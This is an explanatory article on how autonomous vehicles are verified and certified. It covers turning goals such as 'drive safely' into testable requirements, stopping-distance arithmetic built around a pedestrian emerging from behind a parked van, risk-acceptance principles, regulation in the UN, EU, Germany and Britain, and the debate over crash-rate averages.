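# Verifying and certifying autonomous vehicles: from goals such as safe, fast transport to testable criteria

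## What a testable driving requirement is, and why the usual goals are not

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive with nobody steering, braking or watching the road. The hardware and software that do the driving are together called the automated driving system (ADS). Such vehicles are already in commercial use. The robotaxi operator Waymo (2026) reports that its vehicles had driven more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026.

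Verifying and certifying an autonomous vehicle means showing that it drives well enough, both before it goes on the road and for as long as it stays there. Much of the difficulty comes before any test, because people want the car to be safe, quick, comfortable and law-abiding, but a test engineer cannot tell from those words what to measure or which results count as failures.

### How the car drives

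An ADS repeats the same cycle many times a second. Perception software turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as a van at the kerb, a cyclist ahead and a red light. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar measures shapes with laser light, and radar tracks speed and works in heavy rain or fog. Prediction software then estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning software computes a path and a speed, and control software converts these into steering, braking and acceleration.

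Much of this software now consists of components that learn their behaviour from data instead of following written instructions. In an end-to-end system, a single learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions. Waymo's engineers object to purely end-to-end designs because it is hard to see how the model reaches a decision, and they have added a separate layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. The company's vice president for onboard software made the same criticism of competitors in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial interest in drawing this contrast, and Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes the designs of Waymo, Tesla and the British company Wayve as similar. For testing, it matters more whether the software produces intermediate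 results that an engineer can inspect, such as a list of detected objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives roughly this reason for keeping explicit objects and road layouts alongside the model's internal representations.

Engineers classify driving systems by how much of the driving they do, using the levels in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 0 has no automation. At Levels 1 and 2 the system helps a human who is still the driver. At Level 3 it drives by itself but may call on the human to take over. At Level 4 it needs no human fallback but drives only in certain places or conditions, and at Level 5 it has no such limits. An ADS is any system at Level 3 or above. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the range of roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic its makers designed it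 for. A level records who is supposed to do which part of the driving, not how well they do it, so a Level 4 car may still drive badly.

People often mix up verification, validation and certification. Suppose a manufacturer requires its car to leave at least one metre when it passes a parked vehicle. Verification is checking that the car meets this requirement, here by measuring the gap. Validation is checking that the requirement serves the real need, here by finding out whether a metre is enough to protect somebody who steps out. If it isn't, a car can pass verification and still be dangerous. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance of the results of these checks.

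### The parts of a testable requirement

A car on a city street is approaching a van parked at the kerb. A pedestrian may be standing on the far side of the van, hidden from every sensor, and may step into the road. "The car shall pass the van safely" is a reasonable goal, but two honest testers could watch the same run and disagree about whether the car had met it.

A testable requirement has a stated condition, a measurable quantity, a threshold and a method. For the van, with illustrative numbers, it might read: on a dry road in daylight, when a pedestrian dummy emerges from behind a stationary van 15 m ahead of the bumper (condition), the car's speed at contact (quantity) shall be zero (threshold) in each of 50 runs on a test track with calibrated instruments (method). Every part is necessary. Without the condition, a tester could release the dummy 2 m ahead and fail almost any moving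 car, and without the method, two laboratories could report different results for the same vehicle. A testable requirement is not necessarily a good one, since a threshold of 10 mph at contact would be just as testable.

Existing law mixes testable requirements with less testable ones. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) sorts the clauses of UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, into three kinds. Specific clauses, such as the one on following distance, often come with a metric and a reference value, so that each test ends in a pass or a fail. General clauses include the rule that the system shall cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. This is surely the clause the public cares about most, but it has no number, and somebody has to establish which collisions are foreseeable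 and which a driver could have prevented. "Soft" clauses, such as the aim of keeping the vehicle stable in its lane so as not to confuse others, have no strict metric. For these, the manufacturer describes how the system behaves, and the authority reads the reports and makes spot checks.

### Where the vagueness comes from

Goals like "drive safely" are hard to test for at least four reasons: the words have no agreed measure, the aims conflict, nobody can list everything that may happen on a road, and nobody wrote a specification for the learned software. It helps to consider these problems separately because a remedy for one does little for the others.

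"Safe" has a standard technical meaning, the absence of unreasonable risk. But *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) notes that, under the standard behind that phrase, what counts as unreasonable depends on society's moral concepts, which no instrument measures. Definitions of harm also differ. Many technical standards count only physical injury, while broader definitions include harms such as obstructing emergency crews.

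Regulators have adopted the same language. The international rules that UN News (2026) reported in June require an ADS to be free of unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. A draft of the *ads guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the rules, treats that driver as a general concept. It leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the concept, and does not presume that any one approach is better. The European Union's approval regulation adds manufacturers' documentation to the performance tests because the systems are so complex, so legislators evidently did not expect the tests to be enough by themselves.

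A smaller dispute in San Francisco illustrates the same problem. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026) reported a father's complaint that a robotaxi had stopped within 13 feet of his two-year-old daughter and nearly run her over. Waymo answered that the car would not have hit her. The two sides could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether this was a near miss, because nobody had defined how close a stop must be to count as one.

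Even if each word were defined, developers would still need to decide which aim takes priority when aims conflict. Waymo trains its models to produce driving that is "safe, comfortable, and compliant", but that list doesn't rank the three aims. Graubohm and Maurer (2025) write in *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf*, a German text on designing automated vehicles, that developers face partly conflicting interests from the first design stage.

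Let the car travel at 30 mph (13.4 m/s), respond 0.5 s after the pedestrian comes into view, and then brake at 6 m/s². It needs the distance it covers while responding plus the distance it covers while braking:

d = v·t + v²/(2a) = 13.4 × 0.5 + 13.4²/12 ≈ 21.7 m

At 20 mph the same sum gives about 11.1 m. The slower car, however, takes 3.7 s longer over every 100 m, or about three minutes over a five-kilometre trip. If the pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead, the outcomes are these:

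| Speed | Stopping distance | Time per 100 m | Pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 mph | 21.7 m | 7.5 s | contact at about 20 mph |
| 25 mph | 16.0 m | 8.9 s | contact at about 8 mph |
| 20 mph | 11.1 m | 11.2 s | stops 3.9 m short |
| 15 mph | 7.1 m | 14.9 s | stops 7.9 m short |

The fastest speed from which this car can stop within 15 m is about 24 mph. If the pedestrian might appear only 3 m ahead, that speed drops to about 8 mph, and it keeps falling towards zero as the distance shrinks. So "drive safely", taken alone, favours the bottom of the table and then something slower still. "Drive fast" favours the top. "Drive safely and fast" does not choose any row, because every row that is better on stopping distance is worse on time. (The car at 20 mph, incidentally, stops about 13 feet short, the distance at issue in San Francisco.)

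Better engineering can shorten the distance a car needs to stop. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov, talking to Understanding AI about an object appearing from behind a parked car, said that milliseconds matter, and at 30 mph each tenth of a second saved shortens the stopping distance by 1.3 m. But choosing a speed still means trading delay against the risk of injury. That requires knowing how often a pedestrian is actually there, and how much delay people will accept to avoid a given chance of a given injury. Data can help with the first, but the second is a social choice that more testing will not settle.

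A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 closely resembled the van example. A driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl who had come out between stopped vehicles near a school, and she reported minor injuries. According to preliminary findings from the US accident investigator, NTSB, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car braked to under 6 mph before contact, while in the company's model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

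The car was below the limit at the point of impact and, on its maker's model, did better than an attentive human would have, but it still hit a child. A rough calculation suggests that it would have stopped in time had it been going two miles an hour slower. Under steady braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 reduces that square by 17² − 6² = 253. A car that starts at 15 mph has only 15² = 225 to lose, so with the same response time and braking it would have stopped in the space available. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation, and its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) frames the issue as whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". That is a sensible thing to investigate, but the phrase has no threshold attached, so it doesn't settle whether the car should have been doing 15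 mph some forty feet past the end of the slower zone.

A testable requirement must state the conditions in which it applies, and there are too many possible conditions to write down. Op den Camp and de Gelder call the number of scenarios an automated driving system may meet in its lifetime "virtually infinite", and Waymo concedes that it cannot find every rare case by driving.

Accounts of even a single event can differ. NHTSA's opening document describes the Santa Monica child running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, working from video, describes five vehicles queued at a stop sign, with the girl getting out of the fifth and crossing in front of it. A requirement about parked vans would strictly cover neither version. An engineer can widen it to stationary vehicles, and then to anything that hides a person, but each change fixes a gap that somebody has already noticed. Nolte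 and colleagues analyze nearly the same scene, a pedestrian stepping out from a row of parked vehicles, and trace the danger to a specification with no category for areas hidden from the car's sensors. That omission would be just as harmful in a car whose software was written entirely by hand.

For an ordinary program, an engineer specifies what a function must do, a programmer codes it, and a tester checks the code against the specification. A trained pedestrian detector has no such specification. Engineers choose examples and labels, and training adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs mostly match the labels. If the detector then misses a child under an umbrella, the tester can't point to a written requirement it violated or a line of code to correct.

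Researchers disagree about how much of the trouble comes from this last source. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the V-shaped development scheme that matches each level of design with a level of tests. Nolte and colleagues reply that the open world causes much of this breakdown, whatever the software. They seem to be right about the van, since the hidden area was missing before anyone chose a learning algorithm. The child under the umbrella is different, because the engineers may know exactly what they want and still have no way to write it into the model.

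### The DENSO analysis of 2018

*Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2018), from the Japanese car-parts maker DENSO, gave an early classification of these difficulties by system level and development step. The levels were the vehicle's driving system as a whole, subsystems such as perception and planning, and the learned model inside a subsystem. The steps were design, verification (which included validation) and operation.

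Of the three levels, only the whole system interacts with the physical world. At this level, they asked for a defined operating environment and a measure of whether the driving scenes that engineers had collected covered it. Proof by driving alone would take from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of billions of miles, so they looked to simulation, test tracks and the scenario methods of Germany's PEGASUS project.

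At the subsystem level, they reasoned that because a learned model does not generally reach 100% accuracy, the parts around it have to tolerate its mistakes. They proposed stating the model's uncertainty as a statistical measure and surrounding the model with rule-based safeguards and redundant components. Because training is laborious, they wanted to know beforehand whether these additions would compensate for the model's errors. Retraining also carries a risk they called "Change Anything Change Everything", meaning that a small correction can alter parts of the model's behaviour that nobody intended to change.

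They held that engineers cannot write a design specification for the learned model itself in advance, because training is meant to find parameters that no person could set by hand. As a partial substitute, they suggested specifying which conditions the test data must contain, in what proportions, and how accurate the model must be in each. Engineers should also record the training data, settings and random seeds so that others can reproduce the training. After release, conditions on the road drift away from the test data, so somebody has to keep checking how well the two match.

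In the van example, it is hard to connect the requirements at different levels. The vehicle must not hit the pedestrian. The perception subsystem might have to report the pedestrian within some fraction of a second after they become visible, and the model might have to achieve a certain detection rate on single images. Suppose the model detects 90% of pedestrians and processes ten images a second. If its misses were independent, it would miss the same person in five consecutive images, or half a second, once in 100,000 cases. But they are unlikely to be independent, since an umbrella that causes a miss in one image will probably cause another in the next. No simple formula therefore converts a detection rate into a collision rate. Seven years after the DENSO paper, Nolte and colleagues still listed the link between model metrics and system-level safety as a subject for research.

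*Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, a follow-up by Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), reduced the levels to two. It also checked 366 elements of the quality measures in an established family of software standards against four weaknesses of learned models: missing requirements, missing design specifications, poor interpretability and poor robustness. Of the 1,464 combinations, only 20 were a problem, but these include functional correctness, which the standard computes as 1 − A/B, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B is the number of functions considered. Pedestrians may be young or old and may carry bags or umbrellas, and nobody can say whether detecting them all is one function or many, so neither B nor the formula has a definite value.

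Parts of the 2018 picture are out of date. Driverless vehicles now log real mileage, and a pure end-to-end system has no separate perception or planning subsystem, so the middle level, where the DENSO paper recommended putting safeguards, largely disappears. Waymo's checking layer is close to what the paper recommended, but Waymo describes that layer as AI-based too, so it needs testable requirements of its own.

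Getting from goals to criteria usually follows a set order, although in practice engineers go back and forth. Somebody chooses an acceptable level of risk and a human driver to compare the car with. Engineers then fix where the car may drive and what it must do there, write the driving rules in a form that a computer can check, and set requirements for the learned components. Scenario tests follow, along with a calculation of how much evidence is enough. The manufacturer then argues the case for release, and a regulator accepts or refuses it where the law requires approval. After release, monitoring on the road shows which requirements were wrong.

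## Choosing a criterion for "safe enough"

No car can be guaranteed never to hurt anyone, so somebody has to decide how much harm is tolerable before engineers can settle what the car must do. An acceptance criterion sets that limit, for example as a maximum number of injury crashes per million miles. A validation target is the test result that a developer will accept as evidence that the car meets the criterion. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, trace both through ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken. The standard lists four principles for choosing a criterion and permits others. Each of the four needs a benchmark, and they differ mainly in which benchmark they use.

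Risk here means how often harm occurs combined with how bad it is. To estimate it for a whole vehicle, Op den Camp and de Gelder add up three factors over every scenario in the operational design domain:

risk = Σ (exposure to the scenario × probability of a crash in it × severity of that crash)

The table gives the four principles, preceded by the absence of unreasonable risk, which they help to make precise.

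| Principle | A new system is acceptable if | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | society would not judge its risk unacceptable in the context | no formula |
| Positive risk balance | it causes less harm than the human driving it replaces | R(ADS) < R(human) |
| GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good") | it is at least as safe overall as a comparable existing system | R(new) ≤ R(existing) |
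| ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) | any further reduction in risk would cost far more than it is worth | for each measure left out, cost is out of proportion to benefit |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | it adds at most a twentieth of the death rate of the age group least likely to die | R(person, year) ≤ R(minimum)/20 |

### Absence of unreasonable risk

In practice, carmakers apply this definition one hazard at a time. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes how engineers following ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults, list the hazards, analyse the risk of each, reduce the risks until none is unreasonable, and then treat the vehicle as safe. The standard does not explicitly require them to add up the risks, so a car with two hundred barely tolerable hazards could pass. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles,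 covers the vehicle's total risk and counts property damage and harm to animals as well as injuries to people, but it leaves the developer to define "safe" in the safety case.

NHTSA uses the same phrase as a ground for ordering recalls. Under US rules, the judgement depends on factors such as the product's usefulness, the likelihood and severity of harm, and whether a safer design was feasible. The principle therefore works well for forcing the repair of a specific fault, even in a car with a good overall record, but much less well against a car that is mediocre in general. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines a city where every vehicle drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads might be more dangerous than they are now, yet a regulator might find no particular defect to justify a recall.

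### Positive risk balance and GAMAB

A comparison with human drivers provides a criterion. In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry held that licensing automated vehicles can be justified only if they promise at least some reduction in harm compared with human driving, that is, a positive risk balance. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), from eleven companies including BMW, Volkswagen, Intel and Baidu, takes a positive risk balance as its overall goal. Its benchmark is the average human driver in the same operational design domain.

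That benchmark is higher than people tend to assume. Wood and colleagues cite German statistics with an average of 300,000 km between crashes of any severity, and 661 million km between fatal crashes on motorways. Their figure for fatal crashes in the United States is 228 million km. The German figure is nearly three times higher because it covers only motorways, while the US figure covers all roads. A mismatch like this can make a robotaxi look safer or more dangerous than it is. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that even within Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times the death rate per mile of the safest. The human average also includes older cars, driving in snow, and drunk driving. A developer who ignores these differences may credit the software with safety that comes from good weather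 or newer brakes.

Koopman and Widen call one version of this error a risk subsidy. Suppose a new car has automatic emergency braking, which most older cars lack, and the braking alone cuts crashes by more than 10%. The automated driver could then be worse than a human in the same car and still beat the national average. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis of early adopters of one driver-assistance feature, which estimated, after adjustment, an 11% higher crash rate with the feature on than off. A fair test must compare the software with people driving similarly equipped cars.

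There is also no agreement on how much safer than a human the car should be. A RAND report popularised the idea that a 10% improvement is enough to justify deployment. In a survey that Koopman and Widen cite, respondents seemed willing to tolerate a car four or five times as safe as a human, but broad acceptance required about a hundred times. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) assumes a thousandfold improvement, from one death per million hours of driving to one per billion. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) takes its target from commercial aviation, which had about 47 times fewer deaths per vehicle mile than American roads. But the aviation comparison depends heavily on the unit. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2019), in *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving*, count per flight instead and find that somebody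 who flies 20 times a year runs an annual risk of the same order as somebody who drives regularly on German motorways.

GAMAB, which comes from railway engineering, has the same form as positive risk balance but allows any accepted system as the reference. For a first robotaxi the reference is usually human driving, so the two principles nearly coincide. They would differ for a second generation of robotaxis, which would have to match the first under GAMAB, so standards would rise with the technology. New designs might have difficulty meeting those standards at first. Junietz and colleagues reproduce Airbus data in which each new generation of airliners began with a higher rate of fatal accidents than the existing fleet and, after five to ten years, had the lowest rate. A strict reading of GAMAB would probably have barred each of those generations from service.

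### ALARP and minimum endogenous mortality

ALARP, the main criterion in British safety regulation, divides risks into three bands. In one version that Junietz and colleagues report, a risk above about 1 death per 10,000 people a year, roughly the risk of dying on the road, is unacceptable. A risk below about 1 in 10 million a year, the chance of being struck by lightning, requires no action. Between these limits, the developer must keep reducing the risk until the next measure would cost too much for the reduction it achieves.

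Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra sensor on the front corner lets the car see past a parked van a little earlier. It costs $300 per car and prevents one injury crash per 100 million miles. Over a life of 300,000 miles it prevents 0.003 crashes, so it costs $100,000 per crash prevented. Whether the developer must fit the sensor depends on what a prevented injury is worth and how far the cost may exceed the benefit. ALARP is attractive because a good crash record does not excuse leaving out a cheap improvement. It is weak in that two developers with different costs could both satisfy it at different levels of safety.

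Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the death rate of children aged about ten, the lowest of any age group. The railway standard EN 50126 allows a single technical system to add no more than a twentieth of that rate, since people are exposed to many systems at once. On the mortality figures Junietz and colleagues used, the limit is about 2.5 deaths per million people a year. This limits the risk to each individual, whatever the total for society, but it covers only deaths. It is also extremely strict for road traffic. At 1 road death per 10,000 people a year, human driving would exceed it by a factor of forty.

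To turn an annual limit into a limit per kilometre, one has to know how far people travel and how many automated cars they meet. Junietz and colleagues worked this through for motorway systems in Germany, and came out with different limits for different people. The user chooses the car and benefits from it, so they let the new technology add the MEM allowance to the present risk of motorway driving. With 4,000 km of motorway driving a year, that gives 2.15 deaths per billion kilometres, some 40% above the present level. Other road users get little direct benefit, and for them the new risk must stay below 0.25 deaths per million people a year. Their exposure grows with the fleet, so the permitted risk per car shrinks as 1/μ, where μ is the automated share of traffic:

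permitted new risk to others ≤ 6.25 × 10⁻¹¹ / μ deaths per km

At a share of 1%, this permits 6.25 deaths per billion kilometres, which is looser than the user's limit, but at 10% it permits only 0.625, which is far stricter. They estimate that it becomes stricter than the user's limit at about 1.6 million automated vehicles in Germany. The pedestrian behind the van belongs to the group whose limit tightens as the share grows, so a requirement that is adequate for a pilot fleet may be too lax for a mass-market car.

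### How the UN and EU regulations treat risk

A manufacturer might look to the law to learn which of these principles to apply. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines UN Regulation 157 on lane keeping, EU Regulation 2022/1426 on Level 4 systems, and German and British law. It assesses whether each text treats safety as absolute or relative, and which sources of hazard and kinds of harm the text covers.

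Both regulations define "unreasonable" risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle, but neither defines safety or risk itself. Safety is therefore relative, and both regulations allow some residual risk. They also distinguish electrical and electronic failures from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits of the technology. A pedestrian hidden by a van is a problem of the second kind, since every component may be working perfectly.

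The reviewers found much less clarity about harm. In UN Regulation 157, the comparison with a human driver could equally refer to accident statistics, violations of traffic rules or effects on traffic flow. The EU regulation implies harm to life and limb, and gives accident statistics as an example criterion. The reviewers conclude that it remains unclear how a manufacturer could in practice address anything beyond net accident statistics. For instance, a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may or may not count as unsafe. Nolte and colleagues also note that the EU text, unlike the UN text, ties the comparison to the system's operational design domain. Judging by the Pennsylvania figures, the UN text's omission could change the benchmark severalfold.

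They consider German law worse. One clause of the implementing regulation forbids any danger to life and limb, which taken literally would keep every automated car off the road. Another allows the risk typical of local traffic, and a third requires more safety than human drivers provide. They found the British Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 the most consistent. It requires an "acceptably safe standard" and also mentions traffic infractions and inconvenience to the public. Its detailed rules did not yet exist when they wrote.

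### The dispute over averages

In the United States, the industry has mostly argued that automated cars should be on the road because they reduce the total number of deaths. Koopman is the most persistent critic of this argument. He agrees that automated cars should do no worse than humans overall, but denies that this is enough. In his most extreme thought experiment, all cars become automated and American road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but everyone killed is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He doesn't expect anything like this to happen, but anyone who would object to that outcome thinks that something besides the total matters.

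About 7,500 of those 40,000 deaths are pedestrians. In a less contrived example, automation could triple pedestrian deaths and eliminate all the others, and the total would still fall by more than 40%. Risk would have shifted from people in vehicles to pedestrians, but a single crash rate would reflect only the overall improvement. Koopman and Widen call this risk transfer and want none of it to fall on vulnerable groups.

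They also object on grounds of negligence. Courts judge what a driver did on the occasion in question, so a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". On this view, it is unacceptable for a car to run a red light and kill somebody, however good the fleet's average safety record. Regulators already apply this principle to some extent. Tesla had to recall a feature that let cars roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, which broke traffic law regardless of its effect on total crashes.

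Averages can also hide recurring defects. A careless human makes mistakes in one car, but a software fault is present in every car in the fleet and may keep causing the same crash until somebody fixes it. Koopman (2024) therefore proposes a definition of risk that includes the probability of a pattern of losses, weighted by its importance to the people affected. His example is a recall of Tesla's driver-assistance software after an investigation that covered 956 crashes and 29 deaths. Some patterns never appear in crash statistics. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, and nobody definitively showed that any of them caused an injury.

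Koopman concludes that no single number is enough to define "safe enough". He would set several thresholds, all of which a car must meet: total harm, defensive driving, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, no unresolved defects, compliance with road rules, and a few more. Doing better than required on one could not make up for falling short on another.

Wood and colleagues argue that an automated vehicle may be acceptable even if it is slightly less safe than a human driver in rare scenarios, provided it is safer overall. This argument has some force, because a machine that differs from humans will almost certainly be worse than them at something. Junietz and colleagues add that if automated cars become safer with experience, as airliners did, a stricter approval process could, by delaying their introduction, cause more deaths than it prevents. Koopman and Widen object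 that earlier deployment shifts risk from future road users to present ones, who have not agreed to it, and that nobody knows when the promised benefits will arrive.

Nolte and colleagues object more narrowly that a new vocabulary of losses mostly complicates the terminology. They think the existing definition of risk is already wide enough, provided that "harm" includes the violation of things people value, such as mobility and legality.

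Another difficulty for Koopman's approach is that one can always divide road users more finely, and with enough groups, some will appear to do worse under automation by chance alone. Each threshold may also rule out a car that would have reduced deaths. Koopman seems to accept this, and writes in a footnote of "saving potentially not-quite-as-many lives" while meeting the other constraints.

His thought experiments show that a lower death toll is not enough, but not how many lives it would be right to give up for a fairer distribution. Much of his case is a prediction about what the public will tolerate, not an argument about what it ought to accept. The argument about recurring defects seems the strongest, because repairing a known fault usually costs little and makes nobody less safe. Risk transfer is harder, because there may be a choice between fewer deaths and a fairer distribution of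 them.

### From a crash rate to a limit per encounter

Developers can keep a limit on the total and still control how it is made up. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, propose a budget. For each class of consequence, from a fright to a death, somebody sets a maximum frequency. Engineers then sort every possible incident into types, and the contributions of all types must fit within each maximum:

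Σ f(j,k) < F(j), for every consequence class j, summed over incident types k

In one of the incident types Warg and colleagues made up as examples, a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 km/h, causing light injuries in 70% of cases and moderate ones in 30%. In another, a near miss, the car comes within a metre of the person at more than 10 km/h. A definition like that would have settled the argument in San Francisco over the toddler, since the car stopped 13 feet (about 4 metres) away. Warg and colleagues also acknowledge an ethical problem with their method. If children turned out to be harder to avoid than adults, an engineer could assign all the allowed deaths to collisions with children and still meet the overall limit.

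*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the same step under ISO 21448, where developers break overall criteria down into measurable targets for classes of scenario. For the parked van the arithmetic is short. All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Let the overall target T be one injury crash per million miles, and let the share s allotted to pedestrians emerging from behind parked vehicles be 5%:

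T × s = 10⁻⁶ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, or 5 per 100 million miles

Now suppose that a pedestrian steps out in front of the car from behind a parked vehicle once every 1,000 miles, so that the encounter rate e is 10⁻³ per mile. The greatest permissible probability of an injury crash in one such encounter is

p = (T × s) / e = (5 × 10⁻⁸) / 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵

The car may therefore injure the pedestrian in 5 of every 100,000 encounters, or 1 in 20,000. A fleet that drives 270 million miles, as Waymo's had by the middle of 2026, would have 270,000 encounters and could injure 13 or 14 people in this way without exceeding the limit. A vaguer criterion would also permit some injuries, though it would sound less callous because nobody would have to say how many. Testing that a car meets such a limit takes far more than the 50 clean runs of an ordinary track test.

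The result is only as good as its inputs, and each of them is open to dispute:

| What changes | New assumption | Permitted injury crashes per 100,000 encounters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | T = 1 per million miles, s = 5%, e = 1 per 1,000 miles | 5 |
| Benchmark population | sober, attentive drivers, with 0.6 injury crashes per million miles | 3 |
| Benchmark roads | roads five times safer than the average | 1 |
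| Safety margin | four times as safe as the benchmark | 1.25 |
| Severity | fatal crashes only, at 1 per 100 million miles | 0.05 (deaths) |
| Under-reporting | records miss half of human injury crashes, so the true rate is 2 per million | 10 |
| Allotted share | 2% | 2 |
| Allotted share | 10% | 10 |

The benchmark is usually the number of miles people drive in a year divided by the number of crashes they have. Betschinske and colleagues describe an example in ISO 21448 that does this for emergency braking. It uses the highest plausible mileage and the lowest plausible number of crashes to get the strictest value, then adds a safety factor. Excluding drunk drivers from the population makes the limit stricter, and including only careful and competent drivers would make it stricter still.

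Under-reporting has the opposite effect. People often don't report small crashes, while a robotaxi's sensors record every contact. An uncorrected comparison therefore makes human drivers look safer than they are, and correcting it loosens the limit. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, point out that public crash reports for automated vehicles are also incomplete, because they omit the number of miles driven, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

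The choice of severity level matters more than the first column of numbers suggests. A developer who switches from injuries to deaths should not simply keep the 5% share, because pedestrians account for nearly a fifth of American road deaths and probably for a much smaller share of minor injuries. Combining injuries and deaths into one score instead requires someone to decide how many injuries equal a death. Junietz and colleagues assume a factor of ten between neighbouring severity levels, but acknowledge that there is no standard way to choose it.

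An automated car can match the human injury crash rate overall and still be more dangerous to some road users, depending on how much of the total is allotted to each type of crash. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes per 100 million miles, 2 of them with pedestrians emerging from behind parked vehicles. If an automated car is allowed the same total, but 5 of the 100 are allotted to these pedestrian crashes, it could hit such pedestrians two and a half times as often as humans do and offset this by having fewer collisions with other cars. A developer who wants to rule out this risk transfer has to cap each category at the human rate for that category, here 2 per 100 million miles, as well as capping the total.

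Even the encounter rate depends on how an "encounter" is defined and on the car's route. If every parked van with a person behind it counts, there might be one encounter every 100 miles, and the limit per encounter would drop to 5 in a million even though the permitted number of injuries per mile had not changed. The car can also choose streets with fewer parked vehicles, so the rate measured for human drivers may not apply to it.

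Several of these choices together can change the limit nearly seventyfold. With sober drivers as the benchmark, a fourfold safety margin and a 2% share, the limit is 0.3 injury crashes per 100,000 encounters. With a correction for under-reporting, no margin and a 10% share, it is 20. Neither set of assumptions is absurd, so someone who already knew the car's test results could pick whichever set it passed. The developer should therefore fix and publish the assumptions before testing begins.

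## Measuring against a careful and competent human driver

A limit on crash rates compares a fleet with a whole population of drivers. British law and the UN rules also compare the car with one imagined driver, who is "careful and competent" ("competent and careful" in the UN texts). The phrase suits a court, which judges a single piece of driving after the fact. A test engineer needs to know beforehand what will count as good enough, and the phrase specifies no distance, speed or reaction time.

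### How Britain arrived at ten principles

The Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart spent four years reviewing the law on automated vehicles. In their joint report of January 2022 they considered three possible standards, which the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper, lists. An automated vehicle might have to be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver;
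- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident;
- safer overall than the average human driver.

The same collision can count differently under these three standards. Suppose another motorist swerves into the car's lane and the car hits him. Under the first standard, it matters whether a good driver would have avoided the crash. Under the second, the crash may not count at all, because the other motorist caused it. Under the third, the crash is one of many results counted, and the car can make up for it by doing better elsewhere. The second standard would also be lenient towards a car that hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van without looking.

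Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use, and the commissions left the choice to ministers. The government of the time proposed that the vehicles should be as safe as a careful and competent human driver, which 56% of respondents to its consultation supported and 39% opposed. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 then set the aims that authorised vehicles should be at least that safe and that their use should make British roads safer. The Act also requires the transport secretary to write a Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers must consider when they decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and when they assess the fleet each year.

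The Department for Transport asked for evidence in the summer of 2025. Its summary of the 80 responses, *Automated vehicles* (2026), includes some strong objections to the human benchmark. Several respondents thought it unambitious and pointed to the stricter standards in rail and aviation. Others doubted there was a practical way to compare a car with human drivers before it went into service. They proposed judging the quality of the engineering first and making the comparison later, when there was data.

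The department kept the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent human drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. Its main reasons were that a higher standard would exceed the UN rules and delay deployment, and that nobody had defined one or could measure it. The measurement argument is weak because nobody had defined "careful and competent" either, and a measure for that standard could be used for a higher one by adding a margin.

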